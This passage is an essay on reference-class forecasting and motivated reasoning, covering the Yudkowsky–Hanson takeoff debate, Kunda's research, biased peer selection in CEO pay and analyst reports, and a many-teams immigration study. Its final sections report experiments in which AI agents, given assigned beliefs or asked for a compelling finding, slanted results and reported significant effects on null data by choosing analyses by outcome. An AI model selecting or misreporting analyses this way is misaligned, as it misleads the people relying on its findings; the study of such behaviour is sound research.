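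On these assumptions, speed becomes infinite after three years. The plain extrapolation gives two doublings in that time, so computers would be four times as fast. Speed becomes infinite even sooner if the researchers speed up continuously rather than only after each doubling. If *s* is computing speed relative to today and τ is the number of months of research done so far at today's pace, then *s* = 2^(τ/18) and dτ/d*t* = *s*. The solution reaches infinity at *t* = 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.

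Yudkowsky doesn't believe these numbers, since speed would reach physical limits long before it became infinite. He claims only that computing would improve faster than the old trend if the researchers ran on the chips. He supports this with the extreme case of a mind running a million times faster than a human one. It would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and 1.5 million years' thinking in the 18 months that the plain extrapolation allows for one doubling.

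The result is very sensitive to details that Moore's law doesn't cover, such as how much harder each generation of chips is to design than the last. Yudkowsky notes that Intel's research effort also grew exponentially, though more slowly than the power of its chips. If that effort had doubled every 36 months, each doubling of speed would need about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, and a team of fixed size would reach infinite speed after about 61 months instead of 36.

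It also matters how much of the work has to happen outside a computer. Suppose that 6 of the original 18 months go on building and testing, which faster thinking can't shorten. Successive doublings then take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, and never less than 6. Computing would eventually improve three times as fast as before, but there would be no explosion. A commenter under *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* similarly argued that the cost of a chip factory rises exponentially with each generation, so computing power can eventually grow only as fast as the economy that pays for the factories.

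All these versions exceed the old trend at first, so Yudkowsky is right that extrapolating that trend gives a poor forecast for the situation he describes. But the versions range from a modest improvement to infinite speed, and we can't determine from the record of past chips which is most accurate. Yudkowsky concedes that his own model supports only vague, qualitative predictions.

### Hanson's reply

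Hanson objected mainly to the concepts in arguments of this kind. He wrote in a 2008 post, which Yudkowsky quotes at length, that people find it far too easy to invent new mechanisms and abstractions, and that the way to find out whether one is useful is to try it on familiar subjects, where data is plentiful. Remote subjects, he argued, are "just the wrong place to try new things," so there we have little choice but to rely on ideas that have already worked on familiar ones.

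In Hanson's view, doubling time is a reliable concept because economists have measured many doubling times, while there is no comparable record for "intelligence" as a quantity that a machine can reinvest in itself. He wanted Yudkowsky to explain which details his own favoured abstractions left out, why it was safe to ignore them, and how well other people had done with the same ideas.

Yudkowsky agreed that a causal model must fit what is already known, and offered evidence from a related case, computer chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, had a rating of 3,202 and ran at 2.4 billion. It was about 500 points stronger with a fifth of the computing power, which supports his view that better methods can achieve more than additional hardware. However, people wrote both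 programs, so the comparison can't show how well a program could improve itself.

Hanson's own reference class also has trouble meeting his standard. Economic growth is a well-tested concept, but the idea of sudden switches between modes of growth is not. He has only a few examples of such switches, and they group the evolution of brains with the output of factories. These cases are also remote, even though they lie in the past.

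Hanson expected the first great change to come from software copies of human brains, which companies could run in any number once they had the hardware. Yudkowsky thought that faster, larger and above all better-designed minds would matter much more than additional copies. He also argued that Hanson's estimates were too low because the model left out all three improvements, each of which would speed up change. In reply to a draft of the report, Hanson said that he didn't consider a factor negligible just because he left it out, and that every model has to omit important factors. Yudkowsky accepted this but maintained that the omissions in this case all biased the result in the same direction.

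In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson wrote that people keep relying on inside views after being told that outside views work better, because an inside view lets them show off what they know. They justify this by calling the present case exceptional, as they did during the dotcom boom. He expected people to say the same about the singularity, and recommended "a wary open mind".

Yudkowsky read this as an attempt to end the discussion. He complained in the 2010 post that if further argument is a sign of vanity, anyone who keeps arguing loses standing. Hanson replied in the first comment that this was unfair, since he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had and had kept debating them long after the 2008 post. He also regarded inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, with outside views staying close to surface features of known value and inside views relying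 on longer chains of inference.

Another commenter clarified that predicting a certain kind of evidence will be weak is different from refusing to hear it, and that an opponent can even learn from the prediction what sort of argument might succeed. Hanson has the stronger case here, since his post asked for wariness and he did keep listening. But the desire to show off can justify at most a general discount on inside views. It can't show that a particular argument about chips is mistaken, and people can also show off by citing a clever reference class. Yudkowsky suspected that, in cases like these, people search for a class that supports a conclusion they have already reached.

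In a comment on taw's 2009 post, Hanson suggested settling the matter by collecting past disputes about the future, recording which style of argument each side used, and checking which side turned out to be right. Taw held that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view we can realistically expect, and doubted that vague causal predictions do much better than chance. Yudkowsky predicted that the outside view would gradually lose its advantage as the new case became less like the old ones.

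Yudkowsky also foresaw problems with the data. In hindsight, supporters of the outside view could always find a reference class that would have given the right answer, and supporters of causal reasoning could always find one person who had reasoned correctly. Famous disputes are also more likely to concern events that broke with the past, because people tend to forget arguments about questions with obvious answers. He therefore wanted both sides to state in advance what they expected the data to show.

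### "Outside view" as a label

Part of this dispute was about whether the term "outside view" should cover both an extrapolation from four growth transitions and a forecast from hundreds of students' deadlines. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) argues that people should stop using the term because it had come to cover so many methods. He had earlier recommended using the outside view much more, in an enthusiastic summary of the research on forecasting.

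His post opens with someone's argument that because nobody has ever seen an AI take off, any attempt to understand it must use the outside view. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many such events.

He listed what people meant by the term, drawing on his memory of hundreds of conversations. Some meant reference classes. Others meant extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd of experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or starting from a low prior based only on intuition. Some meant only that an idea sounded too much like science fiction. He made a second list for "inside view", and one well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both.

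Kokotajlo thinks each of these methods has its place, but he objects to giving them the credibility that reference classes have earned. Someone who suspects that their community overestimates the speed of AI progress may push their own forecast back by some years and call this the outside view. But they chose the number of years by intuition, and they may have ignored biases in the other direction. The experiments on planning tested a different kind of correction, based on how similar cases turned out. Kokotajlo's rough impression was that only about 20% of uses of the term "outside view" involved a reference class.

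His remedy is to name the method each forecast uses. In his terms, Kurzweil's forecast is a trend extrapolation, and Yudkowsky's use of two events is an analogy. Hanson's forecast falls between the two, because it extends a pattern through a handful of very different cases. Only taw's resembles a reference class forecast, though its 0% figure rests on an assertion.

Two reviewers of the post defended the term "outside view". One said that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their judgement, and that nobody proposes giving up the words "truth" and "entropy", though people misuse them too. This reviewer preferred to ask people what they meant, and had seen the slogan "taboo the outside view" do more harm than good in conversation. The other reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's growth argument an outside view overstated its strength, but still saw a real difference between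 the two lists, because one list's methods look for patterns and the other's look for mechanisms. This reviewer thought neither label implied that a method was good or had science behind it.

Kokotajlo called the more moderate advice very sensible but stood by his own. He doubted that the features shared by the methods on each list affect how much we should trust them. Some people had told him that the slogan helped their conversations, but the reviewer had found the opposite, so he suggested a poll.

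## How preferences can steer the choice

Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would persuade an impartial observer. For someone who wants a new technology to arrive soon, a reference class with a favourable base rate makes a good justification, because it consists of real cases and anyone can check the arithmetic.

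### Accuracy goals and directional goals

A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. In Kunda's account, both goals work by influencing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people use. People with an accuracy goal favour the ones that seem most appropriate, and people with a directional goal favour the ones most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

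People with a directional goal usually don't notice that it affects their reasoning. They feel objective because they have reasoned sensibly from things they remember, but they have recalled only part of what they know and might have justified the opposite conclusion on another occasion. In one experiment, Kunda and two colleagues led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable. Those who came to value introversion recalled more occasions when they had behaved like introverts, and recalled them first. The effect was limited, since extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had learned to value.

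These limits are weaker when terms are ambiguous. People tend to rate themselves above average, especially on vague traits such as sensitivity, which they can define by their own strengths. The tendency weakens when researchers supply a specific definition. "Similar technology" is at least as vague as "sensitive". A forecaster can define it by what the product does, how firms make it, who pays for it or how much it costs to develop, and each definition gives a different reference class.

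People also need enough information to justify the conclusion they prefer. In several studies, people liked a stranger more if they expected to date or work with them. But men who knew little more about a woman than her tastes in food and colours did not rate her more highly when they expected to date her. Kunda inferred that they had too little information to justify a higher rating. The history of technology contains many cases, each with many features, so a longer record may make it easier to defend a preferred forecast.

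A wish to be right can counteract some of this. People who expect to justify their judgements to others often think more carefully and make fewer errors, though in Philip Tetlock's experiments this worked only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to do so. They also need a better method that they can recognize and use. Without one, extra thought can make judgements worse. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details. There is no agreed method for choosing a reference class, so trying harder gives even a sincere forecaster limited help. Kunda suspected that wanting to be accurate might even increase bias in someone who also wanted a particular conclusion, because the extra effort could produce a better justification for it. Nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote.

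### Where a preference can enter

If a forecaster hopes that a new energy technology will be commercial soon, her preference can affect which past cases come to mind, where she draws the boundary of the reference class, which outcome she counts and when she stops looking.

Forecasters rarely have a ready-made list of cases, so they often rely on memory. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that anyone who assembles a class to support a thesis will tend to recall the instances that fit it. A person arguing that novel predictions fail will remember failed predictions, and an opponent will remember successful ones.

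Boundaries matter most when the class is small. In the earlier invented example, 7 of 12 factory-made energy technologies succeeded, a base rate of 58%. If the forecaster drops two failures as untypical, the rate becomes 70%. If a sceptic adds three borderline failures to the original twelve, it becomes 47%. Sports fans make similar exclusions. Fans of a losing team regained faith in it when researchers reminded them of a fluke that might have decided the game, but lost faith when there was no fluke to point to. Kunda cautions that supporters of the two teams may also have started with different beliefs about them.

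The forecaster also has to define the outcome. In a hypothetical case, an inventor patents a device in 1950 and demonstrates it in 1965. Shops first sell it in 1975, and a tenth of households own one by 1995. The device took 10 years to become commercial if she counts from the demonstration to the first sale, and 45 if she counts from the patent to widespread ownership. Both figures are correct, and the same choice affects every other case in the class.

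A forecaster also has to decide when she has looked at enough classes. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski describes reaching a conclusion as "freezing", the point at which a person stops generating and testing hypotheses. A forecaster may stop at the first base rate she finds if she likes it, but keep looking if she doesn't. This uneven search can bias her forecast even if she reports every case accurately and considers only reasonable classes.

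People may also change their beliefs about the comparison group. In an experiment by William Klein and Kunda, participants saw a man get a perfect score in a history quiz. Some expected him to be their partner in a later game, and others expected him to be their opponent. Those who expected to play against him thought the average student was better at the task, which made his score less impressive, but they still judged him better than average. The researchers assigned the roles at random, so earlier beliefs about history quizzes can't explain the difference.

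Forecasters who agree on a base rate can still choose how to apply it to the present case. In one study, people who had put more work into preparing for a test, or expected to, thought they were more likely to have to take it. Yet when asked how likely people in their position were to take it, they gave much the same percentage as everyone else.

### Motive, deception and disagreement

Imagine four people who all cite the twelve factory-made technologies and forecast a 58% chance of success.

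- A founder seeking investment knows that only 30% of the wider class of 200 succeeded, thinks this is the better guide, and leaves it out. This is strategic misrepresentation, meaning a forecast its author knows to be biased.
- An enthusiast thought of the factory-made technologies first, liked the result and stopped looking. He believes his forecast, so this is motivated cognition.
- An engineer with no stake in the answer thinks that the way a technology is made affects its success more than anything else. She may be wrong, but this is an honest disagreement about similarity.
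- An economist has a causal model in which firms cut costs by making the same unit many times. He chose the class because its members share that mechanism.

They publish identical forecasts but would behave differently in other circumstances. If they had to bet their own money in private, the founder would use 30% and the enthusiast would still use 58%. If only 10% of the factory-made technologies had succeeded, the enthusiast would probably have looked for another class, the engineer would have accepted the figure, and the economist would have had to question his model. Real people can combine these types. For example, a founder who repeats a sales pitch for years may come to believe it.

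A well-known experiment on base rates shows how hard it can be to tell motivated reasoning from careful thought or deliberate advocacy. People judging whether a green cab caused an accident usually rely on the witness and ignore how common green cabs are. Participants who were told to answer as the green cab company's lawyer did use the base rate, and put the probability that a green cab was responsible much lower when green cabs were rare. Kunda treats this as evidence that goals affect which statistical rules people use, though she notes that these participants may have just thought harder. Playing a lawyer is also closer to deliberate advocacy than to self-deception.

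Motive is hard to distinguish from honest disagreement. In the 1970s, critics of research on motivated reasoning argued that prior beliefs could explain every supposed example. A smoker who doubts a report on the dangers of smoking may have thought smoking fairly safe before reading it. To isolate motive, researchers have to change what people want without changing what they know, or show that people use a rule when it helps them and drop it when it doesn't. Kunda came close to this by having people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine. A single published technology forecast has no comparison group, so we can rarely tell what its author wanted from the choice of reference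 class alone.

A causal model can be a good reason to choose a class or to reject one. Yudkowsky's 2013 report describes how Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite bricks. A forecaster who knew only that 56 layers had failed to start a self-sustaining reaction could have applied Laplace's rule and given the next layer a 1 in 58 chance of starting one. Fermi had calculated that the reaction would become possible between layers 56 and 57, so the team put in neutron-absorbing rods as they added the last layer. He later correctly predicted which pull on a rod would make the neutron count climb without levelling off.

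The economist's model has no such precise test. If he chose the factory-made technologies before he knew how they turned out, their success rate is a fair check on the model. If he already knew, he shouldn't present the 58% as independent support, because he may have built the model to explain those same cases.

### The selective-search argument

A commenter on *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* describes people making "a selective search for a reference class that supports a foregone conclusion". According to the commenter, the conclusion came from an inside view at best and from wishful thinking at worst. Calling the result an outside view hides the reasoning behind it.

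1. Many reference classes are available.
2. They give different forecasts.
3. No neutral rule decides between them.
4. People have preferences about the answer.
5. Therefore, a class that someone has chosen may add no evidence beyond the preference that led them to it.

**Many reference classes are available.** *Multitudinous outside views*, a forum post by a self-described superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), estimates that a dozen AI researchers would propose at least a dozen classes. Some questions do have an obvious class. Yudkowsky thought Kahneman's curriculum project had one, and that the outside view worked there for that reason. He declined to list what makes a class obvious, because people would then argue over every criterion, and each criterion would create another opportunity for motivated cognition. This worry is reasonable, but without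 criteria, people who disagree about which class is obvious have no way to settle the dispute.

A forecaster's preferences can affect the result because plausible reference classes give different forecasts. If five classes all gave estimates between 35 and 45 years, it would hardly matter which one the forecaster preferred. The choice matters much more in Yudkowsky's 2013 report, which sets out what different growth records suggest about machines that do research on improving machines.

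| Record | Pattern | Suggested result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult computing tasks | Each equal gain needs exponentially more computing power | Progress fizzles and life goes on much as before |
| World economy | Roughly exponential growth | Growth speeds up gradually |
| Evolution of human ancestors | Large gains in intelligence did not need ever longer periods of evolution | One machine improves itself explosively |

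In the first row, the gain from an amount of work *w* is log(*w*). With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 6.908, and reinvesting this raises the gain only to 6.915. The other two patterns don't limit the gain in this way. Other people in the debate cite Moore's law or the progress of chess programs. Each is a single growth record rather than a class with a frequency, but forecasters can choose among them just as freely. Yudkowsky adds that people can dispute whether each record supports the result it is said to suggest, so even those who agree on the record may make different forecasts.

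There is no neutral rule for choosing a reference class, but statistics and background knowledge can rule some out. A forecaster can also use several classes instead of picking one, as *Multitudinous outside views* recommends. In the 2005 exchange, Robin Hanson proposed something more systematic, collecting predictions of events that the predictors had called unprecedented and counting how many came true and how long they took. A multiple regression, which estimates the effects of several features at once, could then account for other differences between the predictions.

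Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had a good idea of what such data would show when he proposed the class. He asked why Hanson hadn't chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. The objection is fair for a single class proposed during an argument. It is weaker against the regression, because critics could add features they thought Hanson had missed and see whether the result changed, though someone would still have to decide which predictions to collect.

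**People have preferences.** Some forecasters don't mind what the answer is, and others care more about their reputation for accuracy than about any one technology. Kunda's evidence shows that directional goals can bias reasoning, but not that everyone has such a goal. For forecasts decades ahead, though, concern for a reputation for accuracy does little to restrain bias, while employers, investors and readers react to the forecast immediately. A forecaster with no other interest in the technology may also want to protect an earlier public prediction.

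**The chosen class may add no evidence.** Finding a favourable class is evidence of success only if it is more likely when the technology will succeed than when it will fail. Suppose enthusiasts could find a plausible, favourable class for 95% of the technologies that go on to succeed and 80% of those that fail. Learning that an enthusiast had found one should then raise a 50% estimate of success to only 54%. If a disinterested person's chosen class would be favourable for 70% of the successes and 30% of the failures, learning that it was favourable should raise the same estimate to 70%. If enthusiasts could find a favourable class equally often for successes and failures, finding one would be no evidence of success. Kunda's point that people need a plausible justification suggests that they sometimes can't find one. If this happens more often with technologies that go on to fail, even a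 steered choice provides some evidence. A reader can learn more by examining the cases in the class than from the mere fact that someone found it.

### The shortest of several estimates

Simple arithmetic shows how far selection alone can move a forecast. Suppose that a technology will take 40 years, and that each reference class gives an independent estimate scattered around that figure. The standard deviation is a factor of two, so about two thirds of estimates fall between 20 and 80 years. If the logarithms of the estimates follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five will be 1.16 standard deviations below the centre on average. The typical shortest estimate is then:

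40 × 2^(−1.16) ≈ 18 years

The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of classes. The averages are geometric means, so 20 and 80 years average to 40.

| Classes considered | Typical shortest estimate | Typical longest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 27 | 59 |
| 3 | 22 | 72 |
| 5 | 18 | 90 |
| 10 | 14 | 116 |

Two people who know the same five classes can therefore differ by a factor of five, without altering any figures, if one always picks the shortest estimate and the other always picks the longest. If the class with the shortest estimate looks too odd to defend in public, the next shortest estimate is still about 28 years.

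A forecaster can also produce this bias without comparing all the classes. Suppose she looks at them one at a time and stops when an estimate is below 30 years. Each class has a 34% chance of giving such an estimate, so she has an 87% chance of finding one among five. On average she looks at fewer than three classes, so her search is unlikely to seem excessive.

The calculation exaggerates the effect if the classes overlap or share data. Suppose the logarithms of any two estimates have a correlation *r*. The typical shortest of five becomes:

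40 × 2^(−1.16 × √(1 − *r*))

This gives about 23 years when *r* is 0.5 and 28 years when it is 0.8. If *r* is 1, all five estimates are identical, so choosing among them makes no difference. But high correlation means that the estimates share most of their errors. A forecaster may find that every class gives an estimate of about 80 years when the true figure is 40, and wrongly take their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

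Selection misleads readers most when they don't know about it. If they know that 18 years is the shortest of five independent estimates with this spread, they can multiply it by 2.24 to get back to 40. The corrected figure has a standard deviation of a factor of about 1.6, smaller than the factor of two for a single class picked at random. In practice, readers rarely know how many classes a forecaster considered, and the forecaster may not remember the ones she dismissed in a few seconds.

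### Two replies to the argument

Motives can bias inside views too. Hanson wrote in 2005 that people who work hard enough can bias any analysis, and that outside views may still be better than the alternatives. Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, describes a long line of research in which goals unconsciously influence slow, systematic thinking as well as quick gut reactions. Some researchers have found the same in expert scientists evaluating evidence. A detailed causal model also gives a forecaster many quantities to adjust. If the predicted time is the product of five factors, raising each by 15% doubles it, and each change may look too small to argue about.

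This reply refutes the claim that motivated choice is a general reason to prefer inside views, but a reference class still deserves less weight if someone picked it because it gave the answer they wanted.

A forecaster's motive doesn't make the forecast false. A founder who wants investment may be right that her technology will succeed. If we learn that she would have cited a favourable reference class in any case, we should ignore her citation and base our estimate on the other evidence. We should go below that estimate only if we had expected her to find a more favourable class than she did.

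It is also easy to accuse either side of motivated reasoning. Kahan warns that people who see it only in those who disagree with them may be showing it themselves. A critic of the founder's forecast does better to point to the class of 200 technologies that she left out, since others can check whether it is relevant without knowing what she wanted.

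## Evidence that people pick convenient comparisons

No published study appears to have directly tested whether technology forecasters choose reference classes because they like the resulting forecast. Such a test would require knowing what the forecasters hoped to find, which classes they considered and which one they reported. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory experiments and from studies of companies and analysts choosing firms for comparison, researchers analysing the same data, and large building projects.

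### Wishes in the laboratory

Kunda reviewed motivated reasoning in general. In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed research on the narrower question of whether wishes make people too optimistic about future events. They judged the evidence limited, although many people take the effect for granted. They also discussed the possibility that wanting an outcome makes people less optimistic about it. For instance, a founder who badly wants her technology to work might brace herself for failure.

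The form of the question also affects how much people's preferences bias their forecasts. In later experiments, participants came to prefer one contestant in a basketball game or an endurance race, watched most of a close contest and then forecast the result. They favoured their contestant more when they predicted the winner than when they judged how likely each result was. Wishful thinking may therefore bias a flat prediction that a technology will succeed more than an estimate of its probability of success.

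These experiments concern people's forecasts, not the comparisons behind them. Kelly and Simmons (2015) come a little closer to studying the comparisons in *People can take the outside view*, a talk about two experiments with online workers. They asked whether people fail to think of what usually happens or think of it and reject it, and concluded that people can take the outside view but don't want to use it. However, rejecting one base rate doesn't necessarily mean looking for a more convenient one.

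In an experiment on advice, forecasters knew that the people judging them liked optimism, and they relied on methods that gave more optimistic but less reliable predictions. They also overestimated how much their judges valued optimism over confidence. This resembles choosing a convenient reference class, but the forecasters were trying to please an audience, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who deceive themselves.

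### Companies that choose their own peers

Large US companies often justify a chief executive's pay by comparing it with pay at a group of similar companies. This peer group works much like a reference class, and the people who choose it know roughly what each candidate firm pays. Companies have had to disclose their peer groups since 2006, so researchers can compare the chosen firms with similar firms that the company left out.

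In *Inside the black box*, Faulkender and Yang (2010) studied the newly disclosed lists and found that companies appeared to favour peers with highly paid chief executives, after allowing for industry, size, visibility, the chief executive's responsibilities and the movement of managers between firms. An earlier version of the article covered 373 companies in the S&P 500 and 235 in an index of medium-sized firms. In that sample, the median pay in the chosen group explained a chief executive's pay better than either the median for firms of similar size in the same industry or the executive's own pay the year before.

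The preference for highly paid peers was stronger where the chief executive also chaired the board or had served for a long time, and where directors sat on many other boards, all of which could weaken oversight. It was also stronger in smaller peer groups, where adding or dropping one company can move the median further.

Bizjak, Lemmon and Nguyen (2011), in *Are all CEOs above average?*, explain that a company can use a peer group to inflate CEO pay by choosing larger peers, choosing peers that pay more, or aiming for a high position within the group. They found that companies mostly chose peers for reasons related to the market for managers, but that the groups still biased pay upwards, especially outside the S&P 500.

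The biased comparison only partly determined pay. Bizjak and colleagues found that raises closed about a third of the gap between the chief executive's pay and the peer group's. At that rate, a chief executive who earns $5 million would get a raise of $0.5 million if a neutral peer group had a median of $6.5 million, and $1 million if the company instead picked a group with a median of $8 million. The choice of peers would double the raise but increase total pay by only 9%, from $5.5 million to $6 million. When a forecaster uses the base rate itself as the forecast, the full bias in the base rate carries over.

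Boards may also have an innocent reason for choosing highly paid peers. A board with an unusually able chief executive might compare her with other able executives because their firms could hire her away. Accounting researchers who tried to separate the two explanations concluded that talent accounts for most of the link between peers' pay and a chief executive's own pay. Because nobody observes talent directly, that result depends on how well their measures capture it. The talent explanation fits long-serving chief executives well, since boards tend to keep able people, but it is less clear why talent should matter more where directors are busy.

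### Analysts and their comparable firms

Financial analysts compare a company with similar ones to judge whether its shares are cheap. Suppose a company earns $2 a share and its shares cost $32. If the analyst picks companies that trade at 15 times their earnings, the estimated value is $30 a share, and the share looks slightly expensive. If the analyst picks companies that trade at 20 times their earnings, the estimate is $40 and the share looks like a bargain, although the company's own accounts are the same.

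*Analysts' choice of peer companies* (De Franco, Hope and Larocque, 2015) was the first large study of how analysts choose peers, the companies they compare a firm with. It covered sell-side analysts, who work for brokers and publish recommendations for investors. The data came from more than 2,500 analysts' reports, read by hand (CFA Institute, 2024). On average, the analysts chose peers with high valuations, and the size of the effect varied with their incentives and ability. The study also found some evidence that these choices helped to justify overoptimistic target prices.

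IR Impact's *Sell-side analysts compare research subjects with high-valuation companies* (2014) reports that analysts' tendency to choose highly valued companies for comparison was stronger when their firm had investment banking ties to the company they were covering. An analyst's honest view of which companies are similar shouldn't depend on who the firm's clients are, unless the firm attracts an unusual kind of client or its analysts know more about them. This makes the finding better evidence of motive than the average valuation of the comparison companies alone.

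Even so, De Franco and colleagues claim only "partial support" for strategic choice, and Hope said in a release from the Rotman School of Management that most analysts use reasonable criteria. An independent measure of similarity could help show when they don't. CFA Institute describes one that divides the number of accounting items two companies both report by the number that at least one reports. If one company reports 270 items, another reports 220 and they share 200, the score is 200/290, or 0.69. The peers that analysts chose averaged 0.68. A test of motive would compare this average with the scores of cheaper companies that the analysts passed over. If those scores were just as high, similarity could not explain the choice.

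### Seventy-one teams and one question

Researchers analysing data have much the same freedom as a forecaster choosing a reference class. In an experiment, Nate Breznau and two colleagues gave 158 researchers in 71 teams the same survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. All the teams reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then did their own analyses.

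*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) analysed the 1,253 estimates these teams produced. Teams in favour of immigration found an average effect of 0.014, which means slightly more support for social programmes. Moderate teams found −0.008, and teams opposed to immigration found −0.019. The difference was clearer at the extremes. Of the opposed teams' estimates, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of those from teams in favour.

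After adjusting for team size, experience and academic discipline, Borjas and Breznau put the gap between the two camps at 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. They traced about two thirds of it to combinations of five decisions:

- whether to merge attitudes to different programmes into one measure
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants in a country or the number arriving
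- whether to use a model that allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to use the 2016 survey

No single decision changed the results much. But only opposed teams used the combinations of decisions that gave the most negative results, and only teams in favour used the combinations that gave the most positive ones.

The original analysis of the experiment controlled for the details of each team's model and concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences in their results. Borjas and Breznau object that this control removes the effect in question, because a researcher's views would influence the result through the choice of model. The same mistake is possible with reference classes. If optimists use factory-made technologies and pessimists use all energy technologies, comparing only forecasters who used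 the same class will make optimism look irrelevant.

Other researchers in the experiment also graded each team's design without seeing its results. Moderate teams scored 0.35 on average, opposed teams 0.03 and teams in favour −0.33. The lower scores might mean that strong views lead to worse research, but Borjas and Breznau note that reviewers may instead have preferred conventional designs, which tended to reproduce the earlier finding of no effect, and that an unconventional design could be closer to the truth.

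#### A dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) challenged this finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the numbers but argued that they depend on how Borjas and Breznau classified disciplines. The adjusted analysis compares teams with others in the same disciplinary category, so four teams that were alone in theirs did not contribute to the estimated effect of ideology. Those teams had supplied 80 estimates, which contradicted the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl reclassified the disciplines so that all four teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weights from the original analysis.

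Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and say that nothing in the comment warrants a correction. They acknowledged in their first article that the sample was small. Only nine of the 71 teams opposed immigration, and some researchers may have hidden such views from the organisers.

Each side ran many models to show that its conclusion was robust. Borjas and Breznau estimated 883 and found an effect of ideology in 88% of them, at a lenient 10% significance level. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a post on the blog statsandsociety, reports that Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 and found a significant effect in three: their opponents' preferred model and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau's models mostly vary details within the original approach, while Auspurg and Brüderl's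 mostly depart from it, so the two results reflect which models each side considered reasonable more than they reflect the teams.

The critics have the stronger argument. The unadjusted association is close to zero and becomes large only after adjusting for discipline. A control can have this effect by removing a real distortion, but statsandsociety points out that Borjas and Breznau never explained why discipline would hide the effect of ideology. The result also depends on how four teams are classified, so it can't establish that researchers' views biased their findings, even if the classification was correct.

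It is also unclear which answer the teams would have wanted. A reader of the blog observed that some libertarians like immigration because they expect it to reduce support for the welfare state. Such a person would welcome a negative estimate. Asking technology forecasters whether they are enthusiastic about a technology could lead to the same problem, since an enthusiast who wants time to prepare may prefer a late date.

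### AI agents with assigned beliefs

Borjas and Breznau could not randomly assign political views to people, but in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned beliefs to AI agents, programs built on a language model that write and run their own analyses. They gave each agent a short statement of belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for any particular result. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The study used 160 agents, 20 for each of two opposing beliefs on each of four questions.

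Agents with opposing beliefs reported different results from the same data on all four questions: immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For immigration, the gap was 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human teams in the 71-team experiment. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real relation to attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained, which can only have come from the agents' choices.

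According to the logs, the two groups had nearly identical results in the first round. The groups diverged as each agent used earlier results to decide what to try next, and diverged further when the agents chose which model to report. In one case, two agents got much the same negative estimate from a simple model. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimate, and planned further adjustments. Both responses are defensible, so an outside reader would have trouble objecting to either. A majority of expert reviewers found no major error in 31 of 40 sampled analyses.

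Miao and colleagues then used AI agents to map the range of results that reasonable analyses of the immigration data could give, and checked where human researchers' results fell in it. If the researchers had chosen at random from these analyses, 5% of their results would have fallen in the most extreme 5% of the range, but 13.5% did. This suggests that researchers selected striking results, though it could also mean that humans consider some sensible analyses that AI agents rarely try.

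Unlike a hopeful forecaster, the agent was told what to believe, and it may have been playing the part, like the participants who answered as a taxi company's lawyer. The experiment still shows that a slant can enter through a series of individually reasonable choices, without any instruction to cheat.

Wanting an impressive result can have a similar effect even when nobody cares about its direction. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading AI agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54% and 98% of the time. An analysis chosen in advance would produce a significant result about 5% of the time.

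Much simpler selection also causes trouble. In one of their simulations without an AI agent, a rule looked at six independent outcomes, picked the one with the smallest p-value 80% of the time and picked at random otherwise. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect.) The chance of reporting a p-value of 0.05 or less is then:

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.95⁶) = 22%

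To test whether an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result, Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent and reran it on many random subsets of the data. Its original analysis looked favourable in some subsets but not in others. The researchers divided the rate at which the agent chose that analysis when it looked favourable by the rate at which the agent chose it overall. A ratio of 1 means the result made no difference. With a ratio of 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 is corrected to 0.06.

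The agents varied a great deal. On data from a well-known 1994 article about the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same analysis every time. On immigration data, GPT-6-Luna tried to limit its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. A stated plan to be careful therefore did not show whether selection had taken place.

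### Cost and demand forecasts for large projects

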